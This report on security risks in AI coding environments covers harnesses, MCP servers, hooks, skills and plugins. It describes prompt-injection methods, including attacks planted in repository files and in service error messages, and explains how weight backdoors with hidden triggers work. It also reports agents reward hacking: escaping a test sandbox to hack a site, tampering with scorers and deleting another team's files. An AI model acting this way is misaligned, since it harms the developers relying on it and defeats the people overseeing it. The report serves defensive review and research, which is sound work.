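# Attack surfaces of AI coding environments: models, tool servers, hooks, plugins and skills

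## What an AI coding environment consists of and why text can attack it

An AI coding environment is a set of programs that lets a language model work on a software project by reading and editing files, running commands and calling outside services. The model only produces text. A second program, the harness, assembles the model's input, asks the developer for approval and carries out the actions the model proposes. Anthropic's Claude Code, which uses the Claude model, and OpenAI's Codex CLI are both harnesses. The environment also includes a code editor and several kinds of add-on, often from different makers.

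These tools are recent. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides them into three generations. From 2020 to 2022, tools such as the first GitHub Copilot completed code as a programmer typed. From 2022 to 2024, chat assistants wrote code in conversation, and the programmer had to copy it into a file and run it. Since 2024, agents have edited the files and run the commands themselves. The dates are approximate, and many of the products are newer than they suggest. Half of the 40 harnesses surveyed in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first appeared in 2025 or 2026.

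According to Maloyan and Namiot, an attacker could corrupt a completion tool's training data or manipulate its suggestions, but a person still had to accept a bad suggestion before it did any harm. The move to agents weakened that check. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan, two security specialists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, point out that a tampered project file or dependency can give an agent instructions that it then carries out.

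Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, went through most of this change as a single product. The company says it went from completing the next few lines of code to "AI teammates that you can give real work to". SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and had renamed the product Grok Build by December. The product kept its harness, which now also drives SpaceX's terminal tool, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Research from before the renaming calls it Cursor.

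### One request, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows an ordinary request through Codex CLI. A developer asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a project.

When the developer types a sentence, the harness sends it to the model with a lot of other text. Codex starts with general instructions and a list of the tools the model may call, each with a name and a written description. The tools are a shell tool that runs commands, a planning tool, web search and, in Bolin's setup, a small server that returns weather forecasts. Then come messages in a fixed order. One describes the sandbox (the limits on which files and networks a command can reach) and when to ask permission. Others contain standing instructions, which Codex gathers from several places, and the name of the current folder. The developer's sentence comes last. Every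 message has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. System text ranks highest, then text that OpenAI labels "developer" (here the harness's own rules and the user's configuration), then user text, then the model's earlier replies.

The model can either finish with a message to the developer or request a tool call. Here it requests that the shell tool display the current README. The request is just structured text containing a tool's name and some arguments, so nothing has happened on the developer's machine yet.

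The harness must then authorize the call. Depending on its security settings, it asks the developer, lets a second model decide, or proceeds without a check. It then runs the command itself or passes the call to the program that provides the tool. Two calls that look alike in the prompt can run under different restrictions, depending on which route they take. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and Bolin states that tools from MCP servers, the outside programs that offer tools to an agent, must enforce their own limits.

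Finally, the harness appends the result, here the README's text, to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message instead of a tool call. If the developer then says the diagram lacks a bike shed, the next request includes the entire history again. Zhu and colleagues describe the same five stages for coding harnesses in general. They sort what an attacker could tamper with during these stages into six groups of attack surface, from repository files to the user's own input.

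Bolin is mostly interested in how much computation the growing list requires. Each prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before, so the server can reuse earlier computation. This design also matters for security, because once an agent reads a hostile sentence, every later request in the conversation includes it. When the list outgrows the model's context window (the most text it can take in at a time), the harness replaces the list with a shorter version, which may or may not include the hostile sentence.

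A short request can also pull a lot of text into the prompt. For "fix the failing tests", Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six likely steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Most of these steps add text that someone other than the developer may have written.

### The parts, and which of them run code

The table defines the parts that an attacker might use. Most of the examples come from Bolin and from Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code*.

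| Part | What it is | Harmless example | Text or code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The language model that reads the prompt and proposes actions | Requests the text of the README | Text only |
| Harness | The program around the model | Codex CLI fetches the README and adds it to the prompt | Both |
| Editor | The program in which the developer views and changes files | Visual Studio Code shows the new diagram | Runs code |
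| Editor extension | An add-on that runs inside the editor with the editor's rights | The Codex extension lets a developer use the agent beside an open file | Runs code, and can pass text to the model |
| MCP server | A program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard | Returns a weather forecast | Both |
| Hook | A setting that makes the harness run a command when an event occurs, without the model choosing it | Checks code style after every edit | Runs code, and can return text |
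| Skill | A folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task | A checklist for releasing a new version | Text, often code too |
| Plugin | An installable bundle that can contain skills, hooks and MCP servers | One package with the release checklist and the style check | Both |
| Instruction file | A project file, such as AGENTS.md, that the harness loads as standing guidance | "Run tests before committing" | Text only |

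The distinctions in the last column are less clear-cut in practice. A local MCP server is a process that the harness starts on the developer's machine, so it runs code there regardless of what its tools do. It also supplies text, first as the names and descriptions of its tools and later as their results.

Skills are the easiest to misjudge because they read like documents. Claude Code loads a skill's short description at the start of a session, and loads the full text only when the developer calls for the skill or the model matches it to the task. A skill's folder may also hold scripts for the agent to run. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* says that the settings at the top of a skill file can define hooks, which stay active for the rest of the session once the skill is used. A reviewer who reads only the instructions below those settings would miss the hooks.

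Plugins can also run code inside the harness's own process. In Claude Code, for example, a type of plugin that Anthropic calls a mod registers JavaScript functions for the harness to call.

An instruction file doesn't run anything, but it has a privileged place in the prompt. Claude Code loads its version, CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session and, according to Anthropic's glossary, delivers it as a user message. If a project has only an AGENTS.md, Claude Code can read that instead. Codex also gives its gathered "user instructions" the user role. A sentence in a file from someone else's project can therefore have the same nominal rank as the developer's own request. The file's instructions also persist, because Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after shortening a long conversation.

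### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an agent reads material containing text that the model treats as an instruction. Suppose the README in Bolin's example contained a sentence instructing coding agents to do something the developer didn't want. The harness would append it to the prompt with the rest of the file, and the model might act on it. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's machine, only a way to put text into something the agent will read.

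*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022 and illustrates it with an example from recruitment. A company's system asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it. The model treats that line as an instruction, although the company meant the whole CV as data.

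Older software had a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the user's input to the database separately from the command, so the database can never interpret the input as a command. This works because databases treat commands and data differently. David C argues that a language model has no such distinction to build on, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far, wherever they came from.

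OpenAI's roles indicate where a message came from and how much weight the model should give it, but nothing outside the model enforces that weight, so roles don't strictly separate instructions from data. David C grants that training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data as data, can lower the odds of an attack. Anthropic's documentation similarly describes a rule in an instruction file or skill, such as one against editing a certain file, as "a request, not a guarantee". If the model may not follow even the developer's own written rules, there is little reason to expect a firm barrier between those rules and a stranger's text.

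David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. He presents this forecast as a strong likelihood, and the technology is still changing. Whether or not he is right, a security reviewer today has to assume that some planted text will get through and ask what it could do then.

### The confused deputy

What malicious text could do depends on whose rights the agent uses. Hardy named this problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, using an example from the computing company Tymshare. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging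 output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler acted with two sets of rights, the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which set to use for which file. A person with fewer rights could therefore get this deputy to use its greater ones, even though no single line of the program was wrong.

A coding agent is in much the same position. The model holds no credentials (unless it has read a file with a password in it). It returns text, and the harness and tools act on that text with the developer's rights. Anthropic describes the extent of those rights as, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." An MCP server for a database logs in with whatever account the developer gave it. Gumbley and Ryan add that developers tend to have elevated privileges, so a compromised assistant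 could move from a laptop into production systems.

To fix the compiler problem, Tymshare first added a way for a program to state which set of rights it was using, but this soon proved too limited because some programs needed more than two sets. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file but not for the billing file.

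This carries over to agents only in part. A harness can give a model fewer tools, or tools that reach fewer files, but it cannot readily tie each action to the person who asked for it. A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, with no reliable record of which sentence in the prompt led to it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and measures the possible damage by the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The rule is sound, but strict obedience to it would severely limit agents in software work, because an agent that had read one outside contributor's bug report could no longer do anything that the contributor could not.

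### Attacks that bypass the model

Prompt injection works only if the model follows the planted text. The model may instead ignore it or mention it to the developer. Zhu and colleagues cite a case where the attack worked. In a copy of the workflow that the coding agent Cline used for sorting bug reports, text in a report's title led the agent to run shell commands, because the workflow trusted the title even though anyone could write one.

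Other attacks do not involve the model. The clearest example uses a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point without the model choosing to run it. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes harmless hooks, such as one that sends a desktop notification when the agent is waiting for an answer and one that formats each file after an edit. Anyone who can write a hook's configuration can choose the command. In Claude Code, that configuration can be in the developer's personal settings, a plugin, a skill or a settings file distributed with the project's code. The configuration entry for a local MCP server is similar because it names a program for the harness to start.

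The main barrier against project files like these is project trust, the decision to let a folder's own settings and instructions take effect. Claude Code shows a dialog for this decision and holds back some of the project's content until the developer accepts. After that, a malicious hook can run without having to persuade the model.

The two kinds of attack call for different defences. Training a model to resist prompt injection makes the first kind less likely to succeed, but doesn't affect commands that the harness runs by itself. Stopping hostile hooks requires careful control over who can change settings, which doesn't protect against a poisoned bug report. The automatic execution that makes a hostile hook dangerous also makes hooks useful to defenders, and Anthropic recommends a hook over a written instruction for any rule that has to hold every time.

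The two can overlap. A hook can send a prompt to a model instead of running a command, and the outcome then depends on the model's judgement. More seriously, one kind of attack can set up the other. Zhu and colleagues cite IDEsaster, a research project that found more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding products, for cases in which an agent's file edits triggered unsafe behaviour in the surrounding editor. The attacker only has to persuade the model to change a file, which coding agents do routinely. The editor then acts on the changed file without consulting the model, and a developer who approved the edit may have seen only a new line in a settings file.

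## Listing the components and who can change them

A security review begins with an inventory, because reviewers can only assess the parts they know about. For ordinary software, the standard inventory is the software bill of materials (SBOM). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners updated their SBOM guidance in July 2026. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* describes an SBOM as "a nested inventory", because a program's components may have components of their own. Each component's fields include its name, version, producer and hash (a fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file does). Under the guidance, whoever makes the list should also mark unknown information explicitly.

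A component list for an AI coding environment needs the same fields and a few more. One records who can change the component, who is often not the person who produced it. One developer may have written a project's instruction file, but anyone who can merge code into the project can rewrite it. The agent can sometimes make changes too. The security company HiddenLayer warns in *How Coding Agents Are Changing Application Risk* (2026) that many agent frameworks keep prompt templates, configuration files and memory where normal operation can modify them.

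The inventory should also show whether the component updates itself, because the version listed for a self-updating component is reliable only on the day it was recorded.

Another field records what interprets the component, which can be the model, the harness, the editor or the operating system. Of these, only the model might ignore a malicious instruction. The last field, reach, lists the files, credentials and network connections the component can use.

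### A fictional inventory

Suppose a developer at a small company works on a booking website. The harness runs in a terminal and requires approval before every edit and command. The developer requests the model by a general name, which the provider can point to a newer version. The plugin comes from the harness vendor's official marketplace.

| Component | Source and version | Who can change it | How a change arrives | What interprets it | What it can reach |
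| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Model | Provider's API; exact version unknown | The provider | By itself | The harness acts on its tool calls | Nothing directly, but it receives the whole prompt |
| 2. Harness | Vendor's installer; 4.1 | The vendor | By itself | Operating system | The developer's files, credentials and network |
| 3. Editor | Vendor's installer; 2.8 | The vendor | By itself | Operating system | The developer's files, credentials and network |
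| 4. Editor extension | Editor's marketplace; 1.9 | Its publisher | By itself | Editor | Everything the editor can |
| 5. Issue tracker (remote MCP server) | Fixed web address; version unknown | The company that runs it | By itself | The model reads its descriptions and results | Public issues, and private repositories through a token |
| 6. Documentation search (local MCP server) | Downloaded package; pinned at 0.7 | The developer | When the developer installs another version | The operating system runs it; the model reads its text | The developer's files, though it needs only one folder |
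| 7. Plugin | Official marketplace; 3.2 | Its author | By itself | Harness | Everything its hook and skill can |
| 8. Style-check hook | Inside the plugin | The plugin's author | By itself | The harness starts it; the operating system runs it | The developer's files and network |
| 9. Release-checklist skill, with a script | Inside the plugin | The plugin's author | By itself | The model reads it; the operating system runs the script | Everything the agent can |
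| 10. Test-writing skill | Project repository; latest commit | Anyone who can merge code | When the developer pulls new code | Model | Everything the agent can |
| 11. Commit-message skill | Developer's home folder; no version | The developer | When the developer edits it | Model | Everything the agent can |
| 12. Instruction file | Project repository; latest commit | Anyone who can merge code | When the developer pulls new code | Model | Everything the agent can |
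| 13. Settings file | Project repository; latest commit | Anyone who can merge code | When the developer pulls new code | Harness | Permissions, hooks and plugins |

Eight of the 13 components can change without the developer doing anything: the model, the harness, the editor, its extension, the issue tracker, and the plugin with its hook and skill. Three more change when the developer pulls colleagues' code. A cautious reviewer would count these too, for a total of 11, because people pull to get the latest code and may not notice that doing so also changes their agent. Only the documentation search and the developer's own skill stay the same until the developer changes them.

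The count depends heavily on the plugin's automatic-update setting. According to Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from official marketplaces by default, but not those from third-party or local marketplaces. With a plugin from a third-party marketplace, the count would fall from eight to five, because the hook and the bundled skill change only when the plugin does. Anthropic also runs a community marketplace whose catalogue pins each plugin to one commit, a saved state of its code.

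The count shows how much of the review could go out of date without anyone at the company making a decision. A high count doesn't mean the environment is unsafe, because automatic updates also deliver security fixes, and the pinned documentation search will keep any flaw it has now.

### Six places where an attacker can interfere

An attacker may not need to change a component. Anyone can open a public issue, and the issue tracker will pass the issue's text to the model while working as intended. The inventory therefore also has to cover the content that passes through components.

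Zhu and colleagues divide attack surfaces into six groups by the resource the attacker controls, which helps with this. They planted attacks from five of the groups in otherwise legitimate coding tasks. The table gives one example of each and shows where the group appears in the fictional inventory.

| Group | Example from the tests | In the fictional inventory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repository and workflow artifacts | Maintenance documents that presented emptying a job queue as part of a repair | The project's code and documents, public issues, the settings file |
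| Agent instructions and skills | An AGENTS.md file that presented a privileged change to a registry as routine maintenance | The three skills and the instruction file |
| Tool interfaces | A documentation tool's description that asked for an unauthorized administrative action | Descriptions and results from the two MCP servers |
| Knowledge and memory | False business records that an unmodified database tool delivered | The documents that the documentation search reads |
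| External services and execution dependencies | A software package that contacted an outside server during installation | The issue tracker's host, and packages the project installs |
| Direct user input | None | Text that the developer pastes into a request |

Zhu and colleagues left out direct user input because they wanted the user's request to be legitimate in every test.

A reviewer has to look beyond the tools. In the case of the false business records, the database tool worked correctly, so inspecting it would have found nothing wrong. The package that contacted an outside server is a different problem, because it did so automatically during an installation the task required.

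The groups overlap. For example, a public issue is a workflow artifact, but it reaches the model as a tool result. The groups are also incomplete as a checklist of components. They describe what an attacker can feed into the harness's cycle of prompts and actions, so the model, harness and editor have no obvious place in them. A reviewer therefore needs both the inventory and the groups.

Researchers have studied some groups of components much more than others. Zhu and colleagues compare their work with ten earlier studies, of which six tested instructions or skills and none tested knowledge and memory. A reviewer will therefore find little published evidence about poisoned documentation or project records, but that doesn't mean these components are safe.

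### What different attackers can do

How exposed a component is also depends on the attacker's position. Maloyan and Namiot define three levels, each with all the abilities of the one below:

- A content injector can post issues, propose code changes, write code comments and publish documentation or web pages, but has no access to private repositories or systems that require a login.
- A tool publisher can also release MCP servers, skills or extensions, possibly through an official marketplace.
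- A network attacker can also intercept traffic or redirect a connection to the wrong server.

A content injector acting alone can't change any of the 13 components. They can propose a change to the test-writing skill, the instruction file or the settings file, but someone at the company would have to merge it. Their easiest way in is the issue tracker, which reads text from strangers and holds a token for private repositories. A later step of the review traces where such text could lead.

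The plugin's publisher can change the plugin, its hook and its bundled skill with one update, and the extension's publisher can change the extension the same way. The publisher of the documentation search has to wait until the developer chooses to install a new version. A network attacker could target the connections to the model provider and the issue tracker, or the update downloads.

Maloyan and Namiot assume that the attacker can't directly modify the agent's system prompt, intercept the main channel between user and agent, or use the developer's machine beyond what the agent exposes. The first assumption covers only direct changes. HiddenLayer points out that tool descriptions and skills often become part of an agent's core instructions, so a tool publisher may get text into a privileged position without changing the system prompt.

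The three levels also leave out a malicious colleague, or an outsider who has stolen a colleague's account. In the example, either could change three components just by merging code. A reviewer should add this attacker, because many teams give merge rights to people they wouldn't allow to configure a colleague's computer.

### What inventories miss

An initial scan of the project's repository finds only three of the 13 components in the example: the test-writing skill, the instruction file and the settings file. It may also show the plugin's name, because Anthropic recommends committing a settings file so that everyone on a team has the same permissions, hooks and plugins.

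Much of the rest is in the developer's personal configuration. Claude Code takes settings from five levels. Anthropic ranks them, from highest to lowest priority, as the organisation's managed settings, command-line options, personal settings for one project, shared project settings, and the user's general settings. The reviewer therefore has to record which value takes effect and where it comes from. A separate file in the home folder contains MCP server configurations and past trust decisions. Developers can move the home-folder files, so a reviewer who checks only the usual location may miss them.

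Skills can come from several places too. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that nine support skills. One of them, Mistral Vibe, looks in two project folders, two home folders and any others the user has configured. Six of the agents accept a shared folder name, so a skill a developer installs for one harness may also load in another. The reviewer should check these folders for every harness on the machine, including ones the developer now rarely uses.

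Bundles also hide components. *@skills* (2026) compares how three products display their add-ons. Claude Code's desktop application lists each plugin with a count of the skills inside it. The Codex application shows plugins and skills in parallel lists, although a plugin can contain skills. Cursor has seven separate categories, including plugins, skills and hooks. In the example, a reviewer who copied the top-level list of plugins would have 11 rows instead of 13, and one of the missing rows would be the hook, which runs after every edit. Reviewers can avoid this by opening each bundle and giving every part its own row, labeled with the bundle it came from.

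Remote servers are harder to track because, as HiddenLayer warns, their operators can update or replace them without the customer's knowledge. The address in the inventory stays the same, and the customer has no program file to hash. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that reviewers need to see what a server shows the agent, including its tool names, descriptions and parameters, because these affect what the agent decides to do. A dated copy of this text would let the reviewer notice changes to it, but not changes to the server's code, so the version should stay marked as unknown.

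Even a complete list of installed components doesn't show which ones the agent used in a given run. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each run, with the version of each relevant skill and whether the harness offered, activated or excluded it. In the example, an investigator could use this record to determine whether the release checklist had contributed to a suspicious action.

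### Published formats

Several organisations have published formats or guidance for such inventories, but none fully fits a coding environment. CISA's guidance applies to AI software but leaves any extra AI-specific fields out of scope. The trade publication TechInformed notes, in *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, that the new baseline has 17 fields instead of seven but no way to check that the list of components is complete, so an inventory could fill in every field for the components it lists and still omit a hook.

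The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Software Bill of Materials for AI* (May 2026) groups its fields into seven clusters, covering the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. It suits a company that builds or hosts a model better than a developer who reaches one through an API, because the developer has no model file to hash and would have to enter "unknown". The working group considered but decided against a separate field for how much autonomy a system has. This omission matters for coding agents, because the same 13 components are more dangerous when the harness approves actions automatically.

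OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has a format for agents called AgBOM. *Inspect with AgBOM* lists six kinds of entry: standard packages, models, capabilities (which include MCP servers), knowledge, memory and tools. OWASP calls for an update whenever the capabilities of a model, server or tool change, which would help with remote servers if something detects the change. In the example, the model and both MCP servers fit, and the harness, editor and extension could count as standard packages. The other seven don't have an entry type of their own, because the format has none for plugins, hooks, skills, instruction files or settings files. OWASP describes the version based on CycloneDX, its established SBOM standard, as a working draft and is still asking for help with the versions based on two other standards.

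CycloneDX's own inventory generator is ahead of the format and already records instruction and skill files. It flags files that contain hidden characters or credentials, and files that mention MCP servers missing from the rest of the inventory. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* describes planned fields for what an agent may do, which tools it may call, where a person must approve an action and what the agent can access. OWASP planned to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026 and expected the standards body Ecma International to approve it in December.

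*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) defines an inventory that records each skill's hash, declared permissions, dependencies, trust score and known vulnerabilities. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a broader list that adds system prompts and the initial contents of memory, but doesn't provide a tool to produce it.

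In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue that a list also needs to show how components depend on one another, such as which agent can call which tool and which approvals that requires. Their program recovers these connections from the source code of agents that developers build with common frameworks, and they ran it on 5,399 such agents. They exclude finished products such as Claude Code, so a reviewer of a coding environment has to work out the connections between add-ons another way.

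## Assessing the model

The model is the first row of the inventory and the one that a developer can examine least. The developer of the booking website reaches it through an API, under a general name, and can't look inside it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from published tests, which cover four separate risks:

- The model obeys instructions in something it reads during a task, such as a public issue.
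- Its weights, the numbers that training sets, carry a hidden rule that changes its behaviour under some condition.
- It takes a harmful or forbidden action that nobody asked for, such as deleting a colleague's files to free disk space.
- It writes insecure code, or copies it from elsewhere in the project.

A model can take harmful actions or write insecure code even when no one is attacking it. The tests for each risk measure different things, so a good score on one risk is weak evidence about the others.

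### Hostile content in the agent's work

The job a developer gives an agent affects how vulnerable the agent is, and so, to a lesser degree, does the wording of the request. In *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues planted malicious code in 20 real open-source projects and gave an agent one of four ordinary jobs: set up the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. They worded each job in four ways, one plain and three modelled on requests that developers had posted on social media, and combined these with three sets of skills and rules. The main experiment was 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, with no person approving actions.

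An attack counted as successful if a secret on the test machine reached the researchers' mock server. This happened in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests, 24.9% for setting up the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. The paper reports a 4.5-fold difference between the highest and lowest rates, but these figures give a 5.3-fold difference.

The researchers also counted how often the agent flagged the planted material, warned the user or refused to run it. In a comparison of the two riskiest jobs, agents did so in 30.9% of setup runs but only 8.2% of test runs. They had opened the planted file in most runs of both jobs, so the gap came mainly from how they treated it. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents treat configuration files as something to check during project setup, but treat test files as something to run.

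The planted material was code rather than a message to the model, so the test covers more than prompt injection. The published rates imply that the secret leaked in about half of the setup runs in which the agent never opened the planted file, so a model could fail even if it ignored every injected instruction.

Wording had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests cut the odds of a successful attack by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 49%. Requests full of typos led to slightly more successful attacks and fewer warnings, but the difference could be due to chance.

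The paper gives two conflicting reasons for the effect of short requests. One is that the agent explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the planted files. The other is that it does less work and stops before running those files. The data better support the second explanation, because agents opened the planted files about as often as with plain requests and didn't warn more often. In one matched pair of runs, the short request led to 37 tool calls instead of 52. Writing terse requests is therefore a weak defence.

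Security rules in the agent's instructions produced more warnings but no clear drop in successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

In smaller experiments with other models and harnesses, running tests was also the riskiest task and drew the fewest warnings. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted attacks best. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable in Codex than in OpenCode, an open-source harness, so these rates depend on the harness as well as the model.

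The place where hostile text appears can matter even more. *CARI*, an October study by Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), looked at output from running services. In its scenario, a developer's agent tests its work against a service that an attacker controls. The service is allowed to report its own errors, but not to change files or read keys on the developer's machine. The attack works when the agent treats the service's error messages as trusted advice on what to do on that machine.

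The researchers tried ten attacks on five models in a simple research harness, and 2,845 of 3,000 trials succeeded (94.8%). A trial counted only if the agent completed the forbidden action, such as sending a fake key to a test server. They then put identical text in three places and made sure that the model read it each time:

| Where the text appeared | Success with GPT-5.4-mini | Success with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
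| --- | --- | --- |
| Project documentation | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| An existing log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| A service's reply to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A test that planted text only in documentation would have made both models look fairly safe.

Attacks succeeded less often in commercial harnesses. On the same project, the success rate with GPT-5.4-mini fell from 84.7% in the research harness to 61.3% in Codex, and the rate with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code. Both products completely blocked some attacks, including one meant to change file permissions. But some of this protection depended on how the attacks were phrased, because success rose to between 33% and 73% when the researchers reworded the three attacks that the products had resisted most.

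These models are several releases old, and the test project was a small to-do application, so 94.8% is not a reliable estimate of the risk in a current product. The effect of placement is the more useful finding, because an agent can't work without reading error messages.

### Injection scores for newer models

Scores for newer models are much better, but they count different things and don't form a ranking.

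OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The second score is more relevant to a coding agent, because indirect injection arrives in outside material such as files and web pages rather than through the conversation itself. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, 2.87% got through. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6.2 models.

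Anthropic's result covers the model and harness together. Claude Code's Auto Mode replaces requests for approval with an automatic safety check, and Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test it against prompt injection. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

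Both results can be right, because the firm measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked, while Rehberger looked for one that would work. Even for scenarios like the firm's, zero successes out of 72 is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. And according to Heaton, Rehberger never told the model to do anything harmful, so a test that only checks whether the model obeys hostile instructions could miss such an attack.

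*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests models on long business tasks and checks whether attackers can achieve goals such as stealing data or manipulating systems. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark on which any attack has worked against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in this claim. If the claim is true, a perfect score for Carbon on another benchmark reflects the limits of that benchmark's attacks.

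A reviewer who records any of these scores should also record the model version, the harness, what counted as a success and whether the attackers could adapt to the target.

### Hidden behaviour in the weights

An attacker who controls part of a model's training can teach it to behave normally until a certain condition holds, and then to do something else. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) defines this as a policy with two branches, in which the system follows a malicious policy when a trigger fires and a benign one otherwise. The trigger can depend on the current input, the surroundings (such as tool descriptions), stored memory and the state of the harness. The attacker wants the malicious branch to work reliably, the benign branch to look ordinary, and the trigger not to fire by accident.

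The trigger could be a secret phrase, but it could also be a combination of topics, a date, the presence of a particular tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. There are too many possibilities to test them all. A tester who uses only a chat window may also never produce a condition that arises in a coding harness.

The model's original developer has the best opportunity to plant such a rule, but other people can also do it by poisoning the training data or distributing an altered version of a model whose weights are public. The developer in the booking example has to trust the provider. A team that downloads a model should also find out who has modified it.

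A dormant instruction in an agent's memory, a skill or a hook can lead to the same harmful tool calls as a rule in the model's weights. Matsuoka reserves the term "model-weight backdoor" for a rule in the weights, because each location needs a different repair. If the weights and a skill are both compromised, replacing the model or removing the skill fixes only one of the two.

Researchers have built models with such backdoors in the lab, often with high success rates. This shows that the attack is feasible, but it doesn't show that any particular released model contains a backdoor. Matsuoka also searched public records for a much larger scenario, in which a dormant implant leads to coordinated destruction by many agents, and found no complete case up to 5 August 2026. That scenario requires many things to go wrong together, so its absence from the record is weak evidence about simpler backdoors.

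Since a reviewer can't rule out a hidden rule, the practical approach is to assess what the model could do if it had one. A model that runs on a company's own machine with no network access can't send data out by itself, whatever its weights contain.

### Harmful actions that nobody asked for

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites this as an example of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task properly.

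In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

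The table gives the share of runs in which some of the 20 models cheated.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The three Google models tested scored from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a reviewer needs the result for the exact model, not just its maker. Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others would score only 0.8%. A team whose work resembled that scenario would still have reason to worry.

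The cheating test measures whether an agent takes a forbidden shortcut on an ordinary task. An injection test adds hostile material and measures whether the attacker gets what they want. These scores, including GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8%, therefore don't measure how often injections would succeed. Gray Swan has a separate benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

Cheating also depends on what an agent has seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. An old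 shortcut in a software project's shared code might have a similar influence, although Vaid's experiments used a shared record of submissions.

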